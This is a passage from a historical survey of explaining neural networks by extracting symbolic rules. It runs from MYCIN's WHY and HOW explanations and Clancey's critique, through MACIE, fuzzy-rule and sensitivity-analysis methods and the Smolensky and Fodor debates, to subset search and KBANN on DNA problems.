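# Explaining Neural Networks by Extracting Symbolic Knowledge: A History from the Late 1980s to 2026

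## What an explanation meant in expert systems before 1988

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights. A trained network can classify DNA sequences or medical cases accurately, but a person cannot tell from its weights why it gave a particular answer. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to supply the reasons by extraction, which means describing what a trained network has learned as symbolic knowledge. Symbolic knowledge consists of discrete statements, such as if-then rules, that a person can read and a program can reason with. This work belongs to neural-symbolic integration, also called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge and reasoning.

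The first people to attempt extraction took their idea of a good explanation from expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as written rules. They drew mainly on MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections.

### A program that printed its rules

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the Stanford group's 1984 book on the project, defines an expert system as a program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, is understandable to people, and accommodates new knowledge easily. Such a program has two main parts, a knowledge base that holds the rules and an inference engine that applies them to a case. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, the original MYCIN had 200 rules, each with a premise and an action. In RULE009, one of the shortest, the premise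 is that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and its shape is coccus, or spherical. The action is to conclude that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of belief that ranges from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

MYCIN worked mostly by backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and the process repeated until the program reached facts it had to request from the physician. It therefore asked every question to test a condition of some rule.

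The explanation facility grew out of that fact and a debugging aid. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) that Shortliffe had added a RULE command, which displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the system's question to a physician. Translation was easy because the rules used only 60 basic functions, each with its own template. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, pushed the group further by arguing that a program must give its reasons in terms a physician can understand, and identify each step and fact so that an expert can correct it. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

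*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a physician's consultation with an expert system. In question 15, the program asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, to determine the category of the organism, and then RULE037. Three conditions of that rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program moves up one level to RULE003, which uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

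The HOW command traces the reasoning downward, from a condition to its basis. The printed conditions are numbered, and when the physician types HOW 1.3, the program shows that "facultative" came from RULE027, which gave 0.8 for that value and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11, because the physician had entered that fact directly.

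The program built these replies from a record called the history tree. Each node was a goal, stored with the questions and rules the program had tried for it and the reason any rule had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down. After the consultation, it could also answer some negative questions, such as why it had ruled out a particular organism, by reporting what had blocked the relevant rules.

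The replies were correct by construction because the program displayed the same rules it had run. Scott and colleagues wrote that "an explanation can simply entail printing each rule or its free-text translation" if the rules adequately show why the program took an action, a condition that later became important.

### What physicians wanted, and what explanations were for

The Stanford group also asked physicians what they expected from such programs. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) reports questionnaire answers from 146 physicians, 46% of whom had no experience with computers. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing held in August 1980. The other 61 were a control group drawn from a random sample, stratified by specialty, of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, 41% of whom replied. One part of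 the questionnaire listed 15 demands a physician might make of a consultation program, and respondents rated each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

The demand that a program explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean score of 1.42. Portability and flexibility came second (1.14), and displaying an understanding of its own medical knowledge came third (0.99). Common sense scored 0.75, and simulating physicians' thought processes scored 0.64. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Only the suggestion that such programs should become the standard for acceptable medical practice scored lower (−0.80).

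The ratings do not fully support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that offered dogmatic advice, even one with impressive diagnostic accuracy. The item that scored −0.45 required perfection, and a physician who thinks perfection unreasonable may still insist that a program be as accurate as a human expert. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that level of accuracy as the one physicians would accept. The study measured what respondents said they wanted, but no item made them choose between a more accurate program and one that explained more. It also did not compare physicians who used a program with its explanations to physicians who used it without them.

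The sample was also narrow. According to the paper, almost all the tutorial participants were academics or had academic affiliations, and the controls came from a similar population. A footnote says the results cannot be generalised with certainty to the country's physicians, although the recommendations a page later say there is no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. Within these limits, the ranking looks fairly solid. The 29 non-physicians who registered for the tutorial ranked the demands in almost the same order. About half of the tutorial participants filled in the form again afterwards, and their average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72 while the relative importance of the items stayed the same.

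Buchanan and Shortliffe list five overlapping reasons for an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand the knowledge in a system to maintain it and use it well. Debugging matters because people build knowledge bases piece by piece, and seeing the active rule helps them find errors. Education matters because users who feel they are learning something are likely to come back. Acceptance grows when users follow the reasoning on a few test cases and find it sensible, because they then more readily believe the next conclusion. Persuasion matters for individual recommendations, because a physician is morally and legally responsible for acting on advice and so has to understand why it is appropriate, and sometimes needs convincing.

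These purposes place different demands on an explanation. Debugging needs an exact record of what the program did, including its mistakes, whereas a plausible story might be enough to win acceptance. MYCIN's builders could ignore the difference because the same printed rule served every purpose. The difference becomes a practical problem once the explanation is separate from the mechanism that produced the answer, as it is with a neural network.

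### Clancey's objection

The printed rules first proved inadequate in teaching. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that reused MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey reports that the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print this rule, but its knowledge base did not contain the reasoning that connects the child's age to the prohibition. The drug accumulates in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, which people regard as a harm worth avoiding.

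RULE543 has a similar gap. It treats the use of corticosteroids as evidence that *E. coli* or one of two other organisms is causing a bacterial meningitis. The medical reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. In one of Clancey's transcripts, a physician who typed WHY three times would reach RULE543 and get no further. The program treated WHY only as a question about which rule needed the information and which goal that rule served, not as a request to justify the rule.

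An explanation also could not show why the program asked a question when it did. MYCIN considered whether the infection was meningitis before it considered whether the infection was bacterial. That order reflected a diagnostic strategy, but the rule expressed it only through the order of its conditions. In other cases the order reflected no strategy, because the program tried competing rules in the order people had entered them. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, attributed the problem to the rule format. The rules condensed underlying models of disease, and people could justify the rules only by going back to those models.

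Clancey did not think that more causal detail would be enough to explain a rule. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. A causal account of the tetracycline rule also has no natural stopping point and soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding. People tend to be satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as stained teeth, and even a false explanation can satisfy them. Medical students had long learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating glucose. Biological research discredited this account, but it remained a useful memory aid.

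Researchers began to study how much detail an explanation should give. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) also complained that MYCIN's rules often omitted causal mechanisms a novice would need. They built a prototype that rated each concept for complexity and each user for expertise. When a near-beginner asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program printed two steps: the gland raises blood calcium, and the high calcium causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added bone breakdown and calcium in the urine.

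Critics objected that a trace of rules, however exact, does not explain why the rules are true. They did not question WHY and HOW as accounts of what the program had done.

### A network has no chain of rules

In a neural network even the trace is missing, for reasons that lie in how its basic element works. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, describes that element, the unit. A unit receives numbers y₁, y₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by the weight w on the connection, adds up the products and subtracts a constant θ:

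x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … − θ

Papers on rule extraction usually call θ the bias, while Hinton calls it the threshold and uses "bias" for its negative. The unit then passes x through an activation function, typically the logistic function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smoothed step that is near 0 when x is well below zero and near 1 when x is well above it.

Suppose a sigmoid unit has three inputs A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, with weights 3, 2 and −6 and a bias of −1. With only A and B on, the weighted sum plus the bias is 4 and the output is about 0.98. With only B on, the output is about 0.73, and with C on it is at most about 0.12. Someone who knew what the inputs stood for could summarise the unit as "A or B, and not C". This summary is easy to read, but it leaves out the difference between outputs of 0.73 and 0.98.

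A useful network has many such units arranged in layers, with one or more hidden layers between the inputs and the outputs. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should represent. The standard training procedure, back-propagation, repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones, and the hidden units end up with whatever roles help reduce it. A concept that people have a word for often corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Hinton calls this a distributed representation. The network's long-term knowledge is stored entirely in which units are connected and with what weights.

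A programmer could still log every multiplication and addition behind a neural network's answer, and the log would be as complete as MYCIN's history tree, but it would contain only numbers attached to unnamed units. MYCIN's rules could be read as reasons because physicians had written them in medical terms before the program ran.

Researchers nevertheless held networks to the expert-system standard that explaining an answer means showing the rules that produced it. In *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988), Gallant used a network as the knowledge base of an expert system, and his program MACIE produced if-then justifications for its answers. Others treated networks' lack of rules as a defect to repair. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) call a trained network essentially a "black box" and argue that people can hardly be confident in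 its reliability on real problems if they cannot understand its decisions. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents compact sets of symbolic rules as a promising way to overcome the same deficiency.

Yet the network's answer did not come from rules, so someone has to construct them afterwards. These rules may misdescribe the network, which could not happen with MYCIN because it printed the rules it had used. Extraction therefore needed measures of success that a rule trace had never required. Towell and Shavlik use accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model or rule set classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Comprehensibility is how easily people understand the rules.

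The accuracy of a set of rules can differ from its fidelity to the network. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly, with two possible answers for each. Rules that agree with it on 95 cases may be correct on anywhere from 85 to 95, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on cases the network got right or wrong. Rules that are also right on 90 cases, and so classify as well as the network, may still describe it poorly, because they may match it on only 80 cases if the two err on different ones.

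Comprehensibility is harder to measure, and Towell and Shavlik call it ill-defined. They inspect individual rules for meaning, but their numerical measures count only the rules and the conditions in them. These counts are useful because nobody can take in a thousand rules, but they are a poor guide to whether a reader will understand a short rule. The tetracycline rule has one condition, and Clancey's point was that a student could read it and still not know why it was there.

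## The first attempts to justify a network's answer, 1985 to 1992

Networks appealed to builders of expert systems because a network learns from example cases, so nobody has to interview a specialist and write down rules. In *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent he filed in March 1985, Gallant called writing and perfecting rules the most time-consuming, difficult and expensive part of building an expert system. He added that experts often have trouble stating what they know as rules. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie identified the same obstacle and reviewed programs that derive knowledge from an expert's decisions on sample cases.

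Some of those programs already produced readable output. Expert-Ease, a commercial product of the time, turned examples into a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Gallant objected that a single wrong measurement could send the program down a branch that never led to the right answer. A network adds up all the evidence, so it usually gives the same answer for a training example and a case that differs slightly from it.

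Neural networks, however, did not give reasons for their answers. Diederich (1992) argued in *Explanation and artificial neural networks* that experience with expert systems had shown explanation to be crucial to users' acceptance of a program. The Stanford survey of physicians only partly supports him, since it recorded what they wanted and not what they used. The first remedies aimed at justification, or giving reasons for a single answer, which is a smaller task than describing everything a network does.

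### Gallant's MACIE

Gallant's program, MACIE (for "matrix controlled inference engine"), stored its knowledge in a table of whole numbers called the learning matrix. Each row stood for a conclusion the program could reach, and each column for a fact that might bear on it. A fact had the value +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. Each row acted as a unit of a neural network, with the numbers as its weights and a step function in place of the logistic function. The program judged a conclusion true if the weighted sum of the facts' values plus a constant was above zero, and false if it was below zero.

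The patent illustrates the scheme with invented diseases. Whether a patient has an "inflamed plethorus" depends on three facts: a fever (weight 2), being overweight (weight −2) and a high white cell count (weight 2). The constant is 0. Suppose the physician has reported a fever and a normal weight but has no blood count yet. The total is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. The blood count can add or subtract only 2, so the total will stay positive, and the program concludes at once that the plethorus is inflamed.

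In general, let K be the total over the known facts and the constant, and let U be the sum of the weights of the unknown facts, ignoring their signs. If K's distance from zero is greater than U, the missing facts cannot change the conclusion. Otherwise, the program picks the conclusion that seems closest to settled and asks the user for the unknown fact with the largest weight in that row. MACIE thus questioned the physician much as MYCIN did, but it chose its questions by arithmetic.

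The same inequality produced the justifications, in steps that Baron (1994) describes in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*. The program lists the facts that pushed the total towards its conclusion and sorts them by the size of their weights. It then adds them one by one to the if-part of a rule until their combined weight exceeds that of all the facts left out. In the plethorus case, the fever and the normal weight together contribute 4 and the blood count could contribute 2, so the rule is that if the patient has a fever and is not overweight, the plethorus is inflamed. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found it amusing that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base".

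MACIE constructs this rule after the fact, but the rule must be true of the unit it came from, because the total keeps its sign whatever values the omitted facts take. The rule is incomplete, however. If the white cell count is also high, all three facts favour the conclusion with equal weight. MACIE would print one of three equally good rules, and a physician who read it would not learn that any two of the three facts are enough to settle the conclusion.

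For problems with exactly one right answer, Gallant grouped the possible conclusions and selected the one with the highest total. His 1987 paper works through an example with three goals and three input variables, where V2 is true and the other two variables are unknown.

| Goal | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
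| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

Only the gaps between the totals matter. G3 leads G2 by 7. V1 has weight 3 for G3 and 2 for G2, so learning its value would change that gap by 1. V3 has weights of −4 and −5 and would also change it by 1. The unknown inputs can close the gap by at most 2, so the program rules out G2. It can do this because V2 is true. If V2 had been false, G2 would have led G3 by 1, and the two unknown inputs could still have reversed the order.

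G1 can still win, because it trails G3 by only 3 and V3 could change that gap by 9, so the program prompts for V3. If V3 is true, the totals for G1 and G3 become 6 and 0, and G1 wins. If V3 is false, they become −4 and 8, and G3 wins. The program doesn't need V1 in either case, because V1 could change the gap by only 1.

Gallant's larger test was a fault-diagnosis problem about an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The network had to use eight gauges, each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time, to identify which of eight faults had occurred, if any. The learning program randomly corrupted the training examples at the same rates. The resulting network scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always giving the most frequent answer and about 750 for a network trained on clean examples. It could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen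 gauges read normal, provided the other gauges fitted the pattern. A specialist writing rules by hand would probably start from the hydrogen gauges and miss such cases, so the example is a fair argument for learning. Gallant scored only the diagnoses, so the test provides no evidence about the quality of the justifications.

There is little evidence on the quality of the justifications. According to Baron, doctors judged the rules from Gallant's medical system "reasonable", but many of the rules it could produce were not pertinent, so Gallant recommended it as an aid to the people who build expert systems, not as a replacement for them. The rules were readable partly because Gallant had laid out the network in layers that stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, so nearly every condition in a rule had a medical name. The exceptions were a few cells he had added to help the network separate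 difficult cases. A justification that depended on one of those cells would have contained a condition that no doctor could interpret.

### From one answer to a set of rules

Saito and Nakano went further in their 1988 paper *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*. ("PDP", or parallel distributed processing, was another name for neural-network research.) They trained a multilayer network on 300 patients, and it diagnosed almost as well as a symbolic expert system, which largely fulfilled the hope of learning from cases instead of interviews. They then extracted symbolic knowledge from the network and compared it with doctors' knowledge.

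That comparison tests whether the rules are medically plausible, not whether they describe the network. A network may rely on a chance pattern in its 300 training patients. A faithful rule would include that pattern and look wrong to a doctor, who might think an unfaithful rule was right.

Baron also describes Saito and Nakano's RN method, which treats the network as a black box. The method starts from a training example that the network correctly classifies as positive. It varies each input in turn, holding the others fixed, until the network's answer changes, and records the range over which the answer stayed positive. Joining the ranges with "and" gives a rule of the form "if the first input lies between these values and the second between those". The method then looks for negative examples that the rule wrongly covers, finds a range around each in the same way, and excludes it from the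 rule. It repeats these steps with new starting examples until the rules cover every positive example.

The cutting out is necessary because ranges that are correct separately can be wrong together. Suppose a network has two inputs, neither below 0, and answers "positive" when their sum is less than 1. Starting from the point (0.3, 0.3), either input alone can rise to 0.7 before the answer changes. The rule "both inputs are below 0.7" therefore covers the point (0.6, 0.6), where the sum is 1.2 and the network answers "negative". The method corrects this mistake only if a negative training example happens to lie in the area the rule wrongly covers. MACIE's rules avoided such mistakes without depending on the training examples, but MACIE had to read the network's weights, while the RN method needs only its answers.

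Hayashi's *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* (1990) applied Gallant's arithmetic to a whole network. Fuzzy rules allow for matters of degree. Three input cells represented each laboratory test, and more of them switched on as the result became more abnormal. Hayashi's extraction procedure set one test result, left all other inputs unknown, and used MACIE's inequality to check whether they could still change the diagnosis. If they could, it followed the largest weights back to another input and added that input to the rule.

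The program then labeled each rule with its certainty, such as "Very True" or "Possibly True", based on the relative size of the weighted sum. It also labeled each condition with its influence, such as "Very Important" or "Moderately Important". Hayashi had set the weights into the intermediate cells at random and left them fixed, so nobody could say what those cells meant. His rules mentioned only the patient's sex and test results, so the cells did not need a meaning.

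Hayashi tested the system on 536 hospital patients who each had alcoholic liver damage, liver cancer, cirrhosis or gallstones. The network diagnosed every training patient correctly but only 75.5% of 163 new ones, so it had partly memorised its training examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, diagnosed 65.0% of the new patients correctly. The procedure extracted 48 rules, 12 for confirming a disorder and 36 for excluding one. Hayashi reports 87.7% accuracy for a set of 12 of these rules.

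That last figure is hard to interpret because Hayashi does not state which patients it covers or how he chose the twelve rules. If it covers the new patients, the rules were right and the network wrong on at least 12% of them, which would make the rules better at diagnosis than the network but a rather poor account of it. Hayashi did not measure the rules' fidelity to the network, and he may not have minded a mismatch. He hoped the method would generate practical knowledge bases and save labour in building expert systems, and for that purpose a rule only has to be correct.

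*A Neural Network with Expert System Functionality* (1994), a European patent document, covers a method for making decisions, explaining them, computing confidence, choosing what to ask next and producing if-then rules from any trained feedforward network. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from inputs to outputs.

### Explanations without extracted rules

Diederich instead changed the network. He worked with connectionist semantic networks, in which the designer codes relations explicitly and arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Because the structure already uses concepts people understand, he could add an explanation component that gave meaningful responses to a limited class of "How" questions. This is closer to MYCIN's HOW command than MACIE is, since nobody has to reconstruct the concepts from the network. But the designer has to supply them, which is work that learning from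 examples was supposed to make unnecessary. The approach also does not help explain an ordinary network trained by back-propagation.

Sensitivity analysis, by contrast, works on any network and needs no rules at all. In 1991, Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, explained it to programmers and supplied the code. (He had founded NeuralWare, a company that sold neural-network software.) The program raises one input x by a small amount d, records the output o, lowers the input by the same amount and records the output again. The sensitivity of the output to that input is

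[o(x + d) − o(x − d)] / 2d

and the program repeats the calculation for every input.

Klimasauskas's example is a network that approves credit when its output is at least 0.5. One applicant gets an output of 0.3 and is refused. The output would be 0.60 with 10% more income and 0.15 with 10% less. It would be 0.40 with 10% lower expenses and 0.25 with 10% higher expenses. Owning a home instead of renting would raise it only to 0.31. By the formula, a 1% change in income moves the output about three times as far as a 1% change in expenses. Klimasauskas concluded that the applicant was refused mainly because their income was too low. An applicant might well find this more useful than a rule, because it also indicates what would have to change.

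Klimasauskas stressed that the result holds only for that applicant, and that for another the most important factor might be home ownership. The method also has trouble with clear-cut cases. If an applicant has a high income and low expenses, and either would be enough for approval, a small change in one of them barely changes the output. Both sensitivities are therefore close to zero, although these two facts secured the approval. A MACIE-style rule would include one of them, because it lists facts that are sufficient for an answer, whereas sensitivity analysis finds the changes that would overturn it. Klimasauskas warned that an input with no effect on its own may matter in combination with others, and suggested enlarging the change until the output moved.

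His demonstration shows one strength of the method, its ability to detect properties of the network that the task does not have. He trained a small network on artificial data with sharp boundaries, at each of which only one input mattered. The analysis showed that the trained network was somewhat sensitive to all its inputs near every boundary, because back-propagation had built the boundaries from overlapping humps. Anyone checking the analysis against experts' knowledge of the task would have counted this finding as an error.

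### The dispute over exact descriptions

Some early findings suggested that symbols could describe a network well. Baron recounts how Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the family trees of two families, one English and one Italian, and then examined its weights. One hidden unit represented a person's nationality, another the generation and a third the branch of the family, although nobody had supplied these concepts. In a network that learned to make the first call in bridge, some hidden units specialised in single suits, and its builders worked out bidding rules from them. Baron cautions that each of these interpretations was specific to its problem and gave no general method.

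Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed a theory in which single units do not normally have nameable meanings. (Connectionism is the modelling of thought with neural networks.) He supposed that human intuition, the kind of skill an expert exercises without consciously following rules, works like a network with distributed representations, where concepts are patterns of activity across many units. The network's equations govern the units, so an analyst has to work out how one pattern affects another, and can usually do so only approximately. A description of the units can therefore be complete, formal and precise, but a description in terms of concepts cannot be all three.

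Smolensky compared the relation to that between classical and quantum mechanics, where the older theory approximates the more accurate one. He made an exception for conscious rule-following, which he thought a symbolic program could describe with reasonable precision. He also rejected the view that networks merely carry out symbolic programs on unusual hardware, but conceded that his own hypothesis would be wrong if that view were right. He stated his hypotheses without defending them, and expected a substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away.

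MACIE's rules do not refute Smolensky, because each is exact but covers only some cases, and he allowed for incomplete descriptions. Any network with yes-or-no inputs also has a complete and exact description, which is a list of its answers to every possible case. The lemonade network, with eight gauges, would need 256 entries. A network with 60 such inputs would need more than a billion billion, too many for anyone to read. If Smolensky is right, the designer of an extraction method has to give up some coverage, some precision or some readability. Disagreement between the rules and the network would then be normal, and it would be sensible to measure it.

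Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued against connectionism. They claimed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because thoughts have parts that the mind can recombine, like the words in a sentence. Symbolic systems have this structure by design, but a network that only associates patterns need not have it. In their view, a network that did have it would be one way of building a symbolic system. They also denied that using features finer than ordinary concepts favoured connectionism, since psychologists had long analysed concepts into features, and whether such features exist does not decide between the two architectures.

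By Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, extraction could in principle recover an exact symbolic description of a network that implements a symbolic system, but rules extracted from any other network attribute to it a structure that it never used. Their argument concerns thought and language, however, and is weaker when applied to a program that sorts patients by a fixed list of test results. Hayashi's rules contain no recombinable parts of the kind they had in mind, and the task does not require any.

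John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this was precisely the flaw in such tasks. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft of his comment on Smolensky's article, McCarthy (1987) found the idea of a level below symbols plausible enough to explore, but doubted that existing networks modelled it. He objected that they dealt only with properties of a single fixed object. One network, which Smolensky had helped to build, identified the type of a room from its contents, such as whether it contained a stove. It could not learn what a butler's pantry is, because that depends on the room's position between kitchen and dining room, and none of the network's inputs described how rooms are connected. Learning this might require an entirely different network.

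McCarthy's point implies a limit on extraction, though he did not draw this conclusion himself. An extracted rule can use only the distinctions that the network has. Even a perfect description of the room network would list only furniture and fittings, not which rooms adjoin.

McCarthy's second example concerned NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English by adjusting about 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for the sound "ch" in romanised Chinese can immediately read Chinese names aloud correctly, but nobody knew how to give NETtalk that fact. McCarthy said the network lacked "elaboration tolerance", the capacity of a representation to take in additional phenomena. Extraction does not provide this capacity, because it carries knowledge only from the weights to symbols. Using a stated fact requires carrying knowledge from symbols to the weights,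 which researchers later called insertion.

After reading Smolensky's reply to his critics, McCarthy added in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that "mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much." He imagined an ordinary computer with a holographic memory, which spreads every item over the whole memory but still retrieves items by address. No particular spot in the memory holds any particular instruction, yet the computer runs the same symbolic program as before.

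If he is right, a network whose knowledge is spread over its weights could still have an exact symbolic description. But the holographic computer is readable because its designers kept the addresses. Back-propagation provides no addresses, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out whether it has some usable equivalent.

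## Rules read from the weights, 1988 to 1993

From the late 1980s, several researchers examined trained networks one unit at a time. They worked out which inputs would switch on each hidden and output unit, wrote these conditions as rules, and combined the rules into a description of the whole network. Later surveys call such methods decompositional.

### Searching for sufficient sets of links

A unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its bias. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with a bias of 9 and five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the sum is at least 10 whatever the values of x₃ and x₄, so "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅" is a valid rule for switching the unit on. The rule is as general as possible, because dropping any condition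 makes it wrong. Without "not x₅", the sum could fall to 6. Two other rules, "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅" and "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", cover the remaining cases in which the unit switches on.

Gallant's MACIE used the same reasoning, but it needed only one rule to justify its answer for a single case. A complete description of the unit requires every such rule. Towell and Shavlik call the systematic search for them the subset method, because it looks for subsets of a unit's incoming links whose summed weights are enough to exceed the bias whatever the other links contribute. The search tries single links first, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally removes any rule covered by a more general one.

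The method assumes that every unit is either nearly on, with an output close to 1, or nearly off, with an output close to 0. A link then carries either its full weight or nothing. Inputs that represent true or false facts meet this condition automatically, but hidden units may not. A hidden unit whose weighted sum is 1 above its bias has an output of 0.73, so a link of weight 4 from it carries only 2.9, and a rule based on the full 4 may be wrong. Towell and Shavlik did not think the assumption was very restrictive, because researchers can make the logistic function steeper. If they replace e⁻ˣ with e⁻⁵ˣ, the same unit has an output of 0.99. Craven objected that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate values. Steepening the function in such a network can change its answers, and the rules then describe the altered network.

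The larger difficulty is the number of candidate rules. Each of n yes-or-no inputs can appear in a rule as true, appear as false or be absent, which gives 3ⁿ possible rules. Reading the weights of a single unit reduces this to 2ⁿ, because an input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on and one with a negative weight can only hinder it. For 20 inputs, that leaves about a million candidates instead of 3.5 billion. Trying the heaviest links first saves more work, since if the heaviest link alone is not enough, no other single link is. Craven notes that the search still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

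In work on medical diagnosis, Saito and Nakano searched for rules that linked inputs directly to the network's answers. They kept the search manageable by capping the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations that occurred in the training examples. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, a cap of four conditions would reduce the number of possible rules from about 7 × 10²³ to fewer than 4 million.

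The cap could also make the rules wrong. Suppose the network outputs "positive" only if x₁ is true and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all false, and the cap allows two negated conditions. As Craven describes the procedure, it switches on x₁ alone and gets "positive", then switches on x₂ and x₃ as well and gets "negative". It therefore accepts the rule "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃", which fails whenever x₄ is true. The cap didn't make the result readable either. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano limited rules to four conditions and still extracted more than 400 for one of their network's 23 outputs.

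*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented KT, an algorithm for single-layer and multilayer networks. KT searched the weights of individual units for rules that confirm or disconfirm a conclusion, and Fu limited the number of conditions in each rule. Fu successfully applied KT to detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

Limiting the number of conditions per rule suits problems whose rules are short. One of the biologists' own rules for Towell and Shavlik's DNA problem had 17 conditions, so their version of subset search capped the number of rules instead. For each unit, the program looked for sets of positive links that exceeded the bias, and then for sets of negative links strong enough to cancel them. Under the resulting rule, the unit is on if every condition in the positive set is true and no cancelling set is completely true. With the caps they chose, the program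 found about 300 rules for each of their two problems. They describe this program as a "straw man" for comparison with their own method, though they add that subset algorithms were the state of the art in the published literature.

### Insert, train, extract

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, built their networks from rules. Their program KBANN (for "knowledge-based artificial neural networks") starts with rules from specialists, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. Ordinary training then corrects the network, and a third step extracts the corrected rules. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, presents this sequence as a general scheme: "approximately-correct symbolic information in, more-accurate symbolic information out".

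The first step, insertion, sets the network's structure and starting weights. Each final conclusion in the rules becomes an output unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit, and each supporting fact an input unit. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with a large weight. For a rule with three conditions, if each link has a weight of 4 and the conclusion's unit has a bias of 10, the unit switches on only when all three conditions are true, because two would give a sum of 8. Where several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN adds extra units to represent the alternatives. It also adds links with weights close to zero, so that training can pick up conditions the specialists left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

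One of their two test problems concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches and starts the expression of a gene. DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, A, G, T and C. According to rules from the biological literature, a promoter needs particular sequences at two contact sites, roughly 10 and 35 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist, or conformation. KBANN turned these ideas into hidden units named minus10, minus35, contact and conformation. Because the rules required exact matches, they classified none of the 106 example sequences as promoters. Half of the sequences were promoters, so the rules were right on 50%.

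The other problem was recognising splice junctions, the points where cells of higher organisms cut out superfluous DNA when making a protein. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples, chosen at random from 3,190, and 21 rules from biology textbooks. These rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, again mostly by classifying them as negative.

Inserted rules help most when examples are scarce. Shavlik reports that on four problems KBANN's networks classified new cases better than standard networks when both had few training examples. On the problems where enough examples were available, the standard networks caught up. Imperfect rules can therefore replace some training examples, which is useful in fields where examples are expensive.

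### Rules that count conditions

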